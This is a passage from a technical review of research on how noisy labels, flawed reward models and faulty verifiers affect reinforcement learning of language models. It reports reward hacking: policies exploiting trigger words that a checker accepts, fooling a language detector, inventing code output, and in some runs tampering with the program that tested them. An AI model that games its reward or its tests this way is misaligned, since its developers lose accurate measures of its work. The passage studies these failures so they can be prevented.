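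Some may also come from the training setup. Gupta and Joshi note that these runs lacked ratio clipping, a standard limit on how far one update can move the policy, and that clipping raised the noisy baseline by about 6 points in a short test. The clean runs are also an imperfect point of comparison. At J = 0.7, Llama-3.2-1B reached 71.0% with corrected rewards, over 5 points above its own clean run. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction may also act as regularisation, but chance differences between runs could produce a similar gap.

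### Wrong labels are not random flips

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against tolerance of noisy rewards. Its experiments used no KL penalty, so the argument about end points doesn't apply to its results.

Earlier researchers trained models on answer keys full of wrong answers and reported surprisingly good results. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of those supposedly wrong answers and found that 8 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original key listed only one. In other cases, the checking software had missed that two expressions were equal. Zhu and Kang filtered the data with GPT-5 Pro, a symbolic checker and a GPT-5 judge, removing 16.4% of it and keeping 12,769 problems whose labels were really wrong.

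Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained only on wrong labels, scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than the same model trained on correct labels, and 10.0 points lower on the harder AIME competition problems. When Zhu and Kang mixed wrong and correct labels, the average drop in score grew steadily, from 1.5 points with 10% of labels wrong to 9.8 with all of them wrong. They found no safe level of noise. The model trained on correct labels improved until about step 600, whereas the one trained only on wrong labels peaked near step 200 and then declined, so the wrong labels did more than slow learning.

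These labels differ from random flips, which are redrawn for each response and weaken the signal equally on every question. A wrong label affects one question and stays wrong in every epoch, so more training repeats the error instead of averaging it out. On that question, every right answer fails and only wrong answers that match the label pass. J is therefore zero if the policy never produces the labelled answer, and negative if it does.

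Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call a wrong label *inactive* when the policy can't produce it and *active* when it can. They compared the two on Qwen3-4B-Base with 800 maths problems, using strings the model was unlikely to write as inactive noise and wrong answers it had just given as active noise. Before training, the model averaged 24.8% on six maths benchmarks.

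With inactive labels, the average was 44.5% at 10% noise and stayed around 36% from 50% to 90% noise. With active labels, it was 38.2% at 10% noise, 35.0% at 70% and 21.7% at 90%, which is worse than no training. The gap was wider on three benchmarks outside maths, where the average at 70% noise was 54.7% with inactive labels and 46.7% with active ones.

Zhu and Kang's wrong labels are active because the model they trained had written them. It received 149% more reward on average from these labels than from correct ones, since it already tended to give the labelled answers. Training also reduced the number of problems it could solve when given several attempts at each. Correcting the rewards for the error rate didn't help, even when the researchers supplied the true rate, because the correction assumes that errors fall evenly on all responses.

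Zhu and Kang call their losses destructive, while Lv and colleagues present losses of similar size as evidence of robustness. Zhu and Kang's model lost a little over 3 points on MATH-500 with half the labels wrong, and Lv and colleagues' model lost 3.8 with rewards inverted on 40% of questions. Zhu and Kang object, with some justification, that random inversions poorly imitate a rule-based verifier, which usually gives the same answer the same verdict every time.

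Inverting a question's rewards does more damage than giving it a wrong label, because inversion rewards every wrong answer instead of just one. This would explain why learning stopped at 50% inversions but continued at 50% wrong labels. It doesn't explain why the model trained only on wrong labels still beat the untrained one when each had a single attempt. J was negative in that case, so accuracy should have fallen. Zhu and Kang found that rewarding only the correct answer format did at least as well, which suggests that the model had mainly learned the format.

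They also tried random integers as labels, and accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. This is a surprisingly large drop, because a model should rarely produce the integer assigned to a problem, so most of these labels should have been inactive and nearly harmless. GRPO's scaling may be part of the reason. If one response in a group of 16 happens to match the label, it scores about +3.9 and each of the others scores about −0.26, so the few chance matches strongly influence training.

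Human errors seem to act more like wrong labels than like flips. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and found mistakes in 372 of them. They trained five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters on the original examples and on a corrected version. The models were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate when trained on the originals.

### Why tolerance varies between models

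Even active noise does little harm to some models. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced a share of correct answers with the model's most frequent wrong answer. With up to 30% of labels wrong, most combinations of model and subject stayed close to their results with correct labels. Qwen models kept their gains in maths and science with up to 70% of labels wrong. Llama models deteriorated in those subjects once 50% of labels were wrong, as did Qwen models on graph puzzles, which are rare in pretraining data.

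"Kept their gains" is a looser standard than that of Zhu and Kang, who count any measurable loss. The maths results also need some caution because Rahman and colleagues use MATH-500 and models from the same family as Qwen2.5-Math-7B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes that model's unusual gains on MATH-500 mainly to test problems in its pretraining data. This objection applies less to Rahman and colleagues' science results.

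Models tolerate this noise partly because those with the right background need very few correct labels. In separate runs with clean rewards, Rahman and colleagues found that Qwen models learned nearly as much maths from 8 problems as from 2,048. By that standard, the 80 correct labels left in Yang and colleagues' set at 90% inactive noise are more than enough.

Correct labels can also improve answers to mislabelled questions. Yang and colleagues trained a model with half of the labels wrong and tracked its most common answer to each training question. Early in training, accuracy rose about equally on correctly and incorrectly labelled questions, but the mislabelled ones later fell behind. They prove that accuracy on mislabelled questions can rise when an update that helps with one question tends to help with others and the share of wrong labels stays below a threshold. The threshold is higher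 when the questions are more strongly linked in this way.

The Llama models seem to have learned individual answers instead. In maths, their training reward rose almost equally fast whatever share of the labels was wrong, so they were fitting wrong answers almost as easily as right ones. Rahman and colleagues also had an AI judge check whether the models' written reasoning supported their final answers. In maths, the judge found that Llama's reasoning did so much less often than Qwen's, even when the answer was correct.

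The difference between the two families is not fixed. In El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments with random flips, Llama-3.2-3B lost almost nothing at J = 0.3, while Qwen3-4B lost 27 points. Earlier training can also change how well a model tolerates wrong rewards. Rahman and colleagues trained the base version of Llama-3.2-3B on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on worked solutions with full reasoning. In reward training with 70% of the labels wrong, this model improved on maths and science benchmarks, while the standard instruction-tuned version did not. When the reasoning was removed from the worked solutions, the gains were only modest.

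## What happens to random label noise once a reward model has learned it?

Random errors in raters' comparison labels enter a reward model once, when developers fit it to those labels. A response that the model overrates as a result stays overrated throughout policy training, whereas a verifier that errs at random makes new errors each time it scores a response.

### How random noise becomes a fixed error

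Suppose that opening an answer with a question makes it neither better nor worse, and that a dataset has 100 comparisons between an answer that does this and one that doesn't. Raters will pick the answer with the question about half the time, with a typical deviation of 5 percentage points. If they happen to pick it 55 times, fitting a Bradley-Terry model to these comparisons will give answers that open with a question a score 0.2 higher.

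That gap of 0.2 is now part of the reward model. At an optimisation strength of β = 10, training multiplies the odds of opening with a question by exp(10 × 0.2), or about 7.4. If the base policy opened with a question half the time, the trained policy does so 88% of the time. If raters had judged each response anew during policy training, their choices would have averaged out and the rate would have stayed near 50%.

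Collecting more labels shrinks the error, but training longer on the same labels doesn't. With 10,000 such comparisons, the typical gap is only 0.02, which raises the rate from 50% to 55%. However, a policy can pick up on many features at once. Among 1,000 unrelated and equally harmless habits with 100 comparisons each, the one most favoured by chance would win about 66% of its comparisons and gain a score advantage of 0.67. The raters in this example have no bias, but the reward model trained on their labels still has a systematic error. The direction of that error is random, so a second reward model trained on fresh labels would reward different habits.

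### How well reward models learn from noisy labels

Reward models can still rank responses fairly well after training on very noisy labels. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people compare two responses on a seven-step scale. Before training, they replaced a share of the labels with random steps on the scale. They tested how often the model scored the better response higher on two benchmarks, where guessing would be right about half the time.

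| Labels randomised | Labels pointing the wrong way (approx.) | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.843 | 0.654 |
| 25% | 11% | 0.804 | 0.655 |
| 50% | 21% | 0.757 | 0.629 |
| 75% | 32% | 0.722 | 0.597 |
| 100% | 43% | 0.532 | 0.452 |

The second column follows from the seven-step scale. Three steps favour each response and one is a tie, so a random label favours the wrong response only three times in seven. Randomising half the labels therefore does much less damage than flipping half of them, which would leave no signal.

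The decline in RewardBench scores is gentle as long as some real labels remain, but it is uneven across categories. With half the labels randomised, the safety score fell only from 0.897 to 0.878, while the reasoning score fell from 0.804 to 0.619. The reasoning score then recovered to 0.724 with 75% of labels randomised, which suggests that chance can move these scores by several points.

Public datasets may contain this much noise. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a tool to flag suspicious labels in five of them. It flagged 1.4% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 6.1% in UltraFeedback, 39.0% in HH-RLHF and 47.8% in SHP. The highest figures probably include many labels that are hard to predict but not wrong, since a reward model would learn almost nothing from a dataset with 48% of its labels reversed.

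Real noise is also less uniform than in these experiments. If raters flip a certain kind of label with probability ρ, a reward model with unlimited data learns to give the right verdict a probability of 1 − ρ. A flip rate of 25% everywhere makes the model less confident but preserves the order of the responses. If the rate is 60% for one kind of comparison, the model learns the wrong order there, and more labels reinforce the mistake. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *CleanRM* that flip rates vary in this way. Raters tend to agree when a reply ignores an explicit instruction, but they disagree when one reply offers practical help and the other offers sympathy.

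Benchmarks like RewardBench also can't show what happens when a policy is optimised against the reward model, and Afsharrad and colleagues didn't train a policy. A benchmark tests how the reward model ranks preselected pairs of responses, whereas training pushes the policy towards the responses that the reward model scores highest.

### Why the highest-scoring response is overrated

Write the reward model's score for a response as U = V + ε, where V is the true reward and ε is the reward model's fixed error. Suppose that V and ε are independent across the base policy's responses, and that both follow normal distributions with mean 0 and variances σV² and σε². For normal variables, the expected V at a given score u is u × Cov(V,U)/Var(U). The covariance is σV², because the error is unrelated to V, and the variance of U is σV² + σε². This gives

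E[V | U = u] = u · σV² / (σV² + σε²)

If the two variances are equal, half of any score is error on average.

Suppose we draw 100 responses and keep the one with the highest score. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51. With σV = σε = 1, the scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the selected response scores 2.51 × √2, or about 3.55, on average. Half of that, about 1.77, is true reward, and the other half is error. The errors average zero over all responses, but selecting the highest score favors responses with positive errors.

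| Responses drawn | Winner's score | Winner's true reward | True reward with a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

The noise removes 29% of the attainable gain at every N, but the true reward keeps rising as N grows. Developers who watch only the reward model's score will think the improvement is twice as large as it is. Scoring the winner again with the same reward model won't reveal the overestimate, because the model will return 3.55 again. A second judge with independent errors would give the winner 1.77 on average.

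Training a policy splits the gain in the same way. The optimal policy weights each response by exp(βU) = exp(βV) × exp(βε), where U is the score, V the true reward and ε the error. Because V and ε are independent, the average true reward rises by βσV² and the average error by βσε². At β = 2 with both variances equal to 1, the policy has an average true reward of 2, an average score of 4 and a KL divergence of 4 from the base policy. If the errors were redrawn each time a response was scored, training would average them out and the policy would reach the same true reward at a KL divergence of 2, so half of the KL divergence comes from fitting fixed noise.

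Selection does worse when the reward model is noisier on some responses than on others. Suppose it scores 50 of the 100 responses exactly and the other 50 with a typical error of 2. The highest-scoring response nearly always comes from the noisy half. Its score is about 5.0, but its true reward is only about 1.0, while the best exactly scored response has a true reward of about 2.2. Discarding the noisy half would therefore more than double the true reward of the selected response.

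### When a few errors are very large

In the normal model, stricter selection always helps. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that it can fail to help if very large errors are common enough. Their results depend on whether the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an error above x falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. Normal distributions are light-tailed.

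Kwa and colleagues first consider keeping only responses that score above a threshold, assuming the true reward V and the error ε are independent. If the error's tail is heavy, and sufficiently heavier than V's, the average true reward of these responses falls back to the base policy's average as the threshold rises. If the error's tail shrinks faster than any exponential and V has no upper limit, the average true reward grows without limit as the threshold rises.

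For example, let the true reward V be standard normal, and let the error exceed x with probability 1/x³ for any x above 1. Responses that score above 10 then have an average true reward of about 0.3, and those that score above 100 average about 0.03. If the errors were standard normal instead, responses that score above 10 would average about 5. The averages differ because a very high score most likely comes from a good response with a fairly large error when errors are normal, but from an ordinary response with an enormous error when they are heavy-tailed.

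This failure can happen even with a KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the base policy's scores are heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy. To construct one, they raise the probability of scoring above some large t to c/t. This adds roughly c or more to the average score, while the KL divergence shrinks to zero as t grows. If scores follow the 1/x³ rule, a policy can score above 10,000 once in a thousand responses, which adds about 15 to its average at a KL divergence of about 0.02. If scores are normally distributed, the same divergence can raise the average by at most 0.2 standard deviations. Because the policy has barely changed, its true reward also barely changes if V is light-tailed.

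This proof doesn't require V and ε to be independent. It shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues note that other policies also score highly and that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents the problem.

Most existing reward models seem to be light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues examined two, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, using random text and, for the larger one, text written by a Llama model. Most scores looked approximately normal. The larger model's scores for random text were ambiguous, but random text is a poor guide to what a policy would write. The researchers also searched for text that the larger model would greatly overrate. Using the best example they found in 1% of responses would have required about 13 units of KL divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment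 under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) reports that common open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts, so its experiments added heavy tails artificially.

These checks measured scores rather than errors, and light-tailed scores only suggest light-tailed errors. Afsharrad and colleagues examined errors directly. When their ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model misranked a RewardBench pair, it scored the worse response 3.8 points higher on average and sometimes as much as 20 points higher. They describe the distribution of these gaps as heavy-tailed, but 433 mistakes are too few to establish how the extreme tail behaves.

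Even when errors have light tails, selecting for high scores can fail to raise true reward if the size of the error depends on the true reward. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true reward, V, is standard normal and the error averages zero at every level of V. Responses with V between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all others have exact scores. Very high scores then come almost entirely from responses in that middle range, and the average true reward of the selected responses falls to zero as the score threshold rises. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that error and true reward are independent throughout. In one of its examples, true reward falls as errors grow, and it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter.

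### What happens when the policy keeps optimising

Researchers call it *overoptimisation* when the reward model's score keeps rising but the true reward falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first systematic measurements of it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters so that they could observe the "true" reward. This model labelled comparisons for training smaller reward models, which had 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against the smaller models and tracked the large model's score.

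With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, the change in true reward fitted

Best-of-N: R = d(a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

where a and b depend on the reward model and the method. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, so d is about 1.9 at N = 100 and 3.2 at N = 60,000. The true reward peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back at the base policy's level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to 60,000.

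Independent normal noise can't produce this peak, because the selection formula makes the true reward rise with the score. Gao and colleagues derive the same formula and conclude that something else must cause the decline. They suggest that noise reduces the initial slope a, while most of the decline comes from responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. Their labels were noise-free, since the response that the large model scored higher always won, so overoptimisation doesn't require random label noise. Kwa and colleagues attribute the decline to a dependence between the error and the true reward.

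More labels improved the true reward and reduced overoptimisation, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training for four epochs instead of one made no difference to the true reward, whereas four times as much data helped substantially. We would expect this if the errors come from the particular comparisons in the dataset.

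Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the experiment with smaller open models and reversed 25% of the labels, because human raters often disagree at about that rate. They trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. With noisy labels, picking the response with the highest average score from up to 12,500 still led to overoptimisation. Using the lowest of the five scores instead prevented it, as did subtracting a penalty for disagreement between the models from the average.

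Averaging probably failed in part because all five models had learned from the same wrong labels. But taking the lowest score did help, which it couldn't have done if their errors had been identical. The models must have disagreed about many of the overrated responses, which allows a cautious rule to avoid them. In reinforcement learning, cautious rules like this one reduced overoptimisation, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty.

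Later work confirmed the basic pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that learn from comparisons without training a separate reward model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) found that, at high KL divergence, a policy trained against a single reward model ended up worse than it started. Collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model between rounds reduced the problem but did not remove it.

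### How much optimisation the labels can support

Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean rule for the effect of dataset size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, true rewards are normal with standard deviation σ, and the gain over the base policy is at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The first limit applies even to a perfect judge. The second arises because M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The labels contain no information about any other response, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM.

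The limit grows very slowly with data, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%. It also implies that developers should let the policy move further from the base policy as they collect more labels, with K growing roughly in proportion to log(pM). Optimising beyond that point mostly exploits the reward model's errors.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter model as the source of true rewards and smaller reward models trained on its labels. They measured the highest true reward each reward model could deliver with up to 8,192 responses per prompt. For the smallest reward model, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, although log M itself fitted almost as well. They then added noise by drawing each label at random from the Bradley-Terry probabilities and keeping it fixed throughout training. This changed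 33.6% of the labels, but the rule still explained 95.1% of the variation.

They also prove that the same form of growth holds with noisy labels, but with a smaller guaranteed gain. The wrong labels stay wrong, but each comparison's label is drawn separately, so the errors average out as the dataset grows. This kind of noise is fairly mild because Bradley-Terry flips fall mostly on pairs of similar quality, where the worse response is only slightly worse. Coste and colleagues' noise also reversed clear-cut preferences.

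All these gold-model experiments leave out one source of error, the biases that human raters share, because the large model that supplies the labels also defines the true reward.

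## What happens when a reward is wrong in a consistent direction?

A policy can't learn to exploit random errors, but many real verifiers consistently misjudge certain kinds of answers. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) audits software that compares maths answers with an answer key. Gupta and Joshi report that four common configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the key but written differently. The audit also found a checker that accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more. A policy can adapt to the first mistake by switching to a notation the checker accepts, which is harmless, but it can adapt to the second by settling for large numbers that are only nearly right.

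### Errors planted in an arithmetic checker

Egashira and colleagues deliberately added such mistakes to an otherwise perfect checker. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, on sums of three to six decimal numbers. Both models initially answered about 20% of the problems correctly, and the researchers chose the difficulty so that training with the perfect checker would raise this to about 90%.

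Some versions of the checker rejected correct answers that had a certain feature, such as the marker that opens a displayed equation. Others accepted wrong answers that were close to the correct one or contained a chosen word. The table shows how often the trained models were right on 500 new problems.

| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
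| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects right answers with the equation marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects right answers without the equation marker | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning. The models first dropped the format that the checker rejected, then learned arithmetic from an accurate reward signal. Systematic false positives led to either a plateau, where accuracy rose but stalled well below that of the clean run, or a collapse.

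If a verifier errs only by rejecting right answers, every rewarded answer is right, so a policy's average reward can't exceed its true accuracy. A policy that earns 85% of the possible reward is right at least 85% of the time. If the verifier errs only by accepting wrong answers, the average reward can't fall below the accuracy, but a policy that earns the full reward may still be wrong every time.

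Qwen and OLMo both still improved in one test with extreme false negatives, where the checker rejected every right answer written in English. It rejected almost everything at the start, so J was close to zero, and the models took longer to improve. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive English words that caused errors in the language detector.

The policy can't always avoid the error this way, and avoiding it can lower performance. OLMo finished about 9 points below its clean run when it had to use the equation marker. If a verifier rejects every answer in some subject, the policy can't avoid the error and learns nothing about that subject.

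### Why "python" did more damage than "Certainly"

Either word made any answer pass, but each also led the model to write in a style it already associated with that word. After opening with "Certainly", the model wrote an ordinary worked solution, and its arithmetic was mostly correct. With "python", it wrote code and invented the output.

Once nearly every response contains the trigger, nearly all of them earn the same reward, which leaves GRPO few differences to learn from. Training on "Certainly" therefore stalled while the model was still fairly accurate. With 16 attempts per problem, the Qwen model trained on "Certainly" solved 90.0% of the problems, compared with 91.0% for the clean model, so it had become less reliable but could still solve almost as many problems. The model trained on "python" solved only 4.0% with the same number of attempts.

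Egashira and colleagues measure how well a trigger goes together with right answers by its *conditional advantage*:

C(t) = (1/|S_t|) · Σ A\*(y), summed over the responses y in S_t

Here t is the trigger and S_t is the set of sampled responses that contain it. A\*(y) is the normalised score that GRPO would give a response y if the verifier were perfect. C(t) is positive if responses with the trigger are right more often than average, and negative if they are right less often.

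If every problem were equally hard, this would simplify to C(t) = (a_t − a)/√(a(1 − a)), where a is the policy's overall accuracy and a_t is its accuracy when the trigger appears. At a = 20%, responses with the trigger are right about 31% of the time if the conditional advantage is 0.27, and about 15% of the time if it is −0.13.

The researchers tested this measure on three-word phrases. They sampled 9,216 responses from OLMo before reward training and recorded each phrase's frequency and conditional advantage. They then trained a separate model for each of 51 phrases, with a checker that accepted any response containing that phrase. Four of the phrases show the pattern:

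| Trigger phrase | Conditional advantage | Starting frequency | Final accuracy | Accuracy if the starting mix were kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 0.27 | 12.1% | 68% | 70% |
| "add the first" | 0.21 | 5.1% | 72% | 85% |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% | 65% |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% | 80% |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to a plateau whether they were common or rare, because they spread along with correct solutions. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. One of these, "Reason step by", comes from the prompt's instructions, and the model trained on it ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage disappeared, and the model learned almost as well as with a perfect checker.

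The last column roughly estimates how accurate each model would be if training removed the rejected responses and kept the accepted ones in their original proportions. It treats all problems as equally hard. For "reason step by", about 35% of the accepted responses would be wrong at the start, for an accuracy of 65%. For "let me verify", about 20% would be wrong. The actual results were much worse for the first phrase and better for the second, so training must have changed the proportions in opposite directions.

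### When accepted errors feed on themselves

By the reward alone, a policy is perfect once everything it writes passes, however much of it is wrong. Which of these policies it ends up with depends on the path that training takes. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, describe that path for a verifier that accepts every right answer and some wrong ones. Let q be the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Under idealised training with exact gradients, q grows whenever

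(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q · |s_H − s_G|² > 0

where s_G, s_H and s_N are the directions in which the model's parameters would move to make right answers, accepted wrong answers and rejected answers more likely.

The sign of the first term depends on what else changes as the policy learns to give right answers instead of rejected ones. If this learning also makes right answers more likely relative to accepted wrong ones, the term is negative and reduces accepted errors. The second term is never negative and grows with q, so training pushes harder toward accepted errors when they are more common. If an error is common at the start, the second term can therefore outweigh a negative first term, while a rare error dies out.

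In a simulation by Moya and colleagues, accuracy rose steadily when q started at 10%, rose and then fell when it started at 30%, and fell from the start when it started at 50%. The results for "let me verify" and "reason step by" are consistent with a threshold in q, though the threshold will differ between tasks.

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove that, for a simplified policy with a single prompt, wrong rewards barely affect training if they fall only on responses that are improbable enough at the start. The bound on that initial probability tightens exponentially as training gets longer, so a rare trigger that does no harm in a short run isn't guaranteed to stay harmless in a long one.

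They also prove that some consistent errors help. A policy can get stuck on mediocre responses it already produces often, and giving those responses too little reward can push it toward better ones.

Starting frequency also explains why the same faulty checker can affect two models differently. Egashira and colleagues repeated the "python" test on the instruction-tuned model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. It never wrote "python", so it learned as if the checker were perfect. But when the checker accepted near misses, this model usually collapsed, whereas the two base models only plateaued.

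A trigger also loses much of its effect if it works only some of the time. Suppose a wrong answer containing "python" passes with probability p. Its average reward is p, while a right answer always gets 1. At p = 100%, being right brings no extra reward. At p = 50%, doing the arithmetic earns a higher average reward than using the trigger once the model gets more than half its sums right. In the experiment, the models didn't exploit the trigger at 50%. At 80%, Qwen began to collapse but started to recover after about 100 steps.

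Gupta and Joshi attribute the result at 50% to a low conditional advantage. This can't be the reason, because conditional advantage uses true rewards and doesn't depend on how often the checker makes a mistake.

### Why a smaller error region can be worse

Egashira and colleagues first used a checker that accepted answers within a certain distance above or below the correct answer. They then removed half of this range, so the checker accepted near misses only above the correct answer, or only below it. The new checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start of training, but the models finished with lower accuracy, especially OLMo.

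A model that can't compute the exact answer does best by aiming at the middle of the accepted range. Suppose the right answer is 100 and the model's typical error is 5. If the checker accepts anything from 90 to 110, the best target is 100, and about 95% of answers pass. If it accepts only 100 to 110, a model that aims at 100 passes about 48% of the time, while one that aims at 105 passes about 68% of the time. The narrower checker accepts fewer wrong answers, but it trains the model to overestimate.

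Error rates on a fixed test set would therefore rank these two checkers in the wrong order. J would too, because both checkers accept every right answer and the one-sided checker accepts fewer wrong ones.

### How much checking by a perfect verifier helps

Egashira and colleagues also tested whether occasional use of a perfect verifier could prevent these failures. When they used it on one step in ten, training was delayed where it had previously plateaued. With "python", training still collapsed, only slightly more slowly, and preventing the collapse required a perfect verifier on every second step.

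The models usually kept using the trigger even when their accuracy recovered. They learned to combine it with correct working, so the faulty checker gave every response the same reward. Training steps that used that checker then provided no learning signal, and the models learned only from the perfect verifier.

Developers can't tell from the training log alone when they need such checks, however much data it contains. Moya and colleagues prove this by pointing out that the prompts, responses and verdicts would be identical if the accepted wrong answers were right.

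The researchers' own remedy is to audit some of the accepted answers. They trained a small model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace digits according to given rules, using a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Every prompt included a hint that would pass this check but was otherwise wrong. After ordinary GRPO training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers, but true accuracy was only 2.2%. When the researchers audited a quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to push the model away from confirmed errors, accuracy reached 95.2%. The shortcut was unusually easy to find in this test, because 30% of the model's earlier training examples had demonstrated it. The researchers also assumed that the audits were always correct.

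### A leaky test suite that did little harm

The errors in these experiments were deliberate, and most were easy to exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied errors that occur naturally in MBPP, a widely used set of short Python tasks with about three tests each. Some wrong programs pass these tests every time. An extended version, MBPP+, adds about 105 tests per task.

Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the design and the criterion for harm before seeing the results. Two groups of models trained on the same 250 tasks with the same settings, but one group was rewarded for passing the original tests and the other for passing the additional ones. The main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, with five runs per group.

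The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but the models trained on them scored only 0.20 points lower on tasks outside the training set. The upper bound on the loss was 0.75 points, half of the 1.5 points that Zhang had set as the limit for a negligible effect. But both groups had improved by less than 3 points on the unseen MBPP tasks, so a loss of 0.75 points, which the study can't rule out, would be at least a quarter of that gain.

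The inflated reward did go to some incorrect programs. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the additional tests and found that about 48% were wrong. Most of the others failed because of problems such as faulty tests or invalid inputs.

These errors probably did little harm because they had no common feature. With "python", one habit earned a reward on every problem, whereas a wrong program that passes MBPP's incomplete tests on one task earns nothing on the next. The models had also made the same kinds of mistakes before training, and the share of rewarded programs that failed the additional tests didn't grow over 400 steps. It also didn't grow in 800-step runs with two other small models, although one of those tests could have missed a modest increase. Zhang concludes that the reward selected mistakes the models already made and didn't teach them to exploit the tests.

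The result may not extend to larger models or longer tasks, which offer more opportunities for a general shortcut. The evidence on tasks with weak tests is also mixed. After training on the original tests, the main model scored 1.6 points lower on unseen tasks of this kind, but a second model scored 1.4 points higher.

### What 58 studies have in common

Gupta and Joshi's survey of 58 studies includes these arithmetic and Python experiments. They conclude that the harm from a verifier's errors depends less on how often they occur than on whether the policy can find and reproduce them. Random errors mostly slow learning. Systematic errors that the policy can't trigger, such as wrong answer keys, lower accuracy gradually or have a limited effect. Plateaus and collapses come mainly from false positives that the policy can trigger reliably.

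Whether a model finds an error in its reward can depend on luck and on the model's earlier training. In one study, a policy trained against an AI judge collapsed in 5 of 10 otherwise identical runs. In another, models could earn rewards by tampering with the program that tested them, and two of eight learned to do so. Of six models first trained on examples of which only 1.2% contained tampering, two began tampering within 100 steps, and their true performance collapsed.

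Policies can also take a long time to exploit a consistent bias. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) planted eight biases in an AI judge to see when policies would exploit them. Gupta and Joshi report that policies exploited six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. A short trial run would have missed some of these biases.

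The conclusion explains past results better than it predicts new ones. Gupta and Joshi call a false positive exploitable if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it, and developers may not know this until they have trained the policy. They can measure conditional advantage beforehand, but only with access to true rewards. Zhang's more practical method takes 16 answers per task from the untrained model and compares the verdicts of the weak and strong tests. The resulting ranking of tasks closely matched where false positives later earned rewards, with a rank correlation of 0.80, but it did not show whether those rewards would do damage.

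Gupta and Joshi also acknowledge that their evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Few of the models exceeded 32 billion parameters, and most tasks were mathematical. Several central results come from a single run or a single pairing of policy and judge. Because the studies differ widely in models, budgets and standards, they compare the direction of effects, not their size. Their distinction between random and systematic errors comes from Egashira and colleagues, whose main results held across three random seeds and on a 32-billion-parameter model, but only for arithmetic.

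### When an accurate judge applies a faulty rubric

So far the mistakes have come from the verifier, but designers can also make them earlier, when they turn their intentions into a rubric. The error in a response's score then has two parts:

score − true reward = (score − correct rubric score) + (correct rubric score − true reward)

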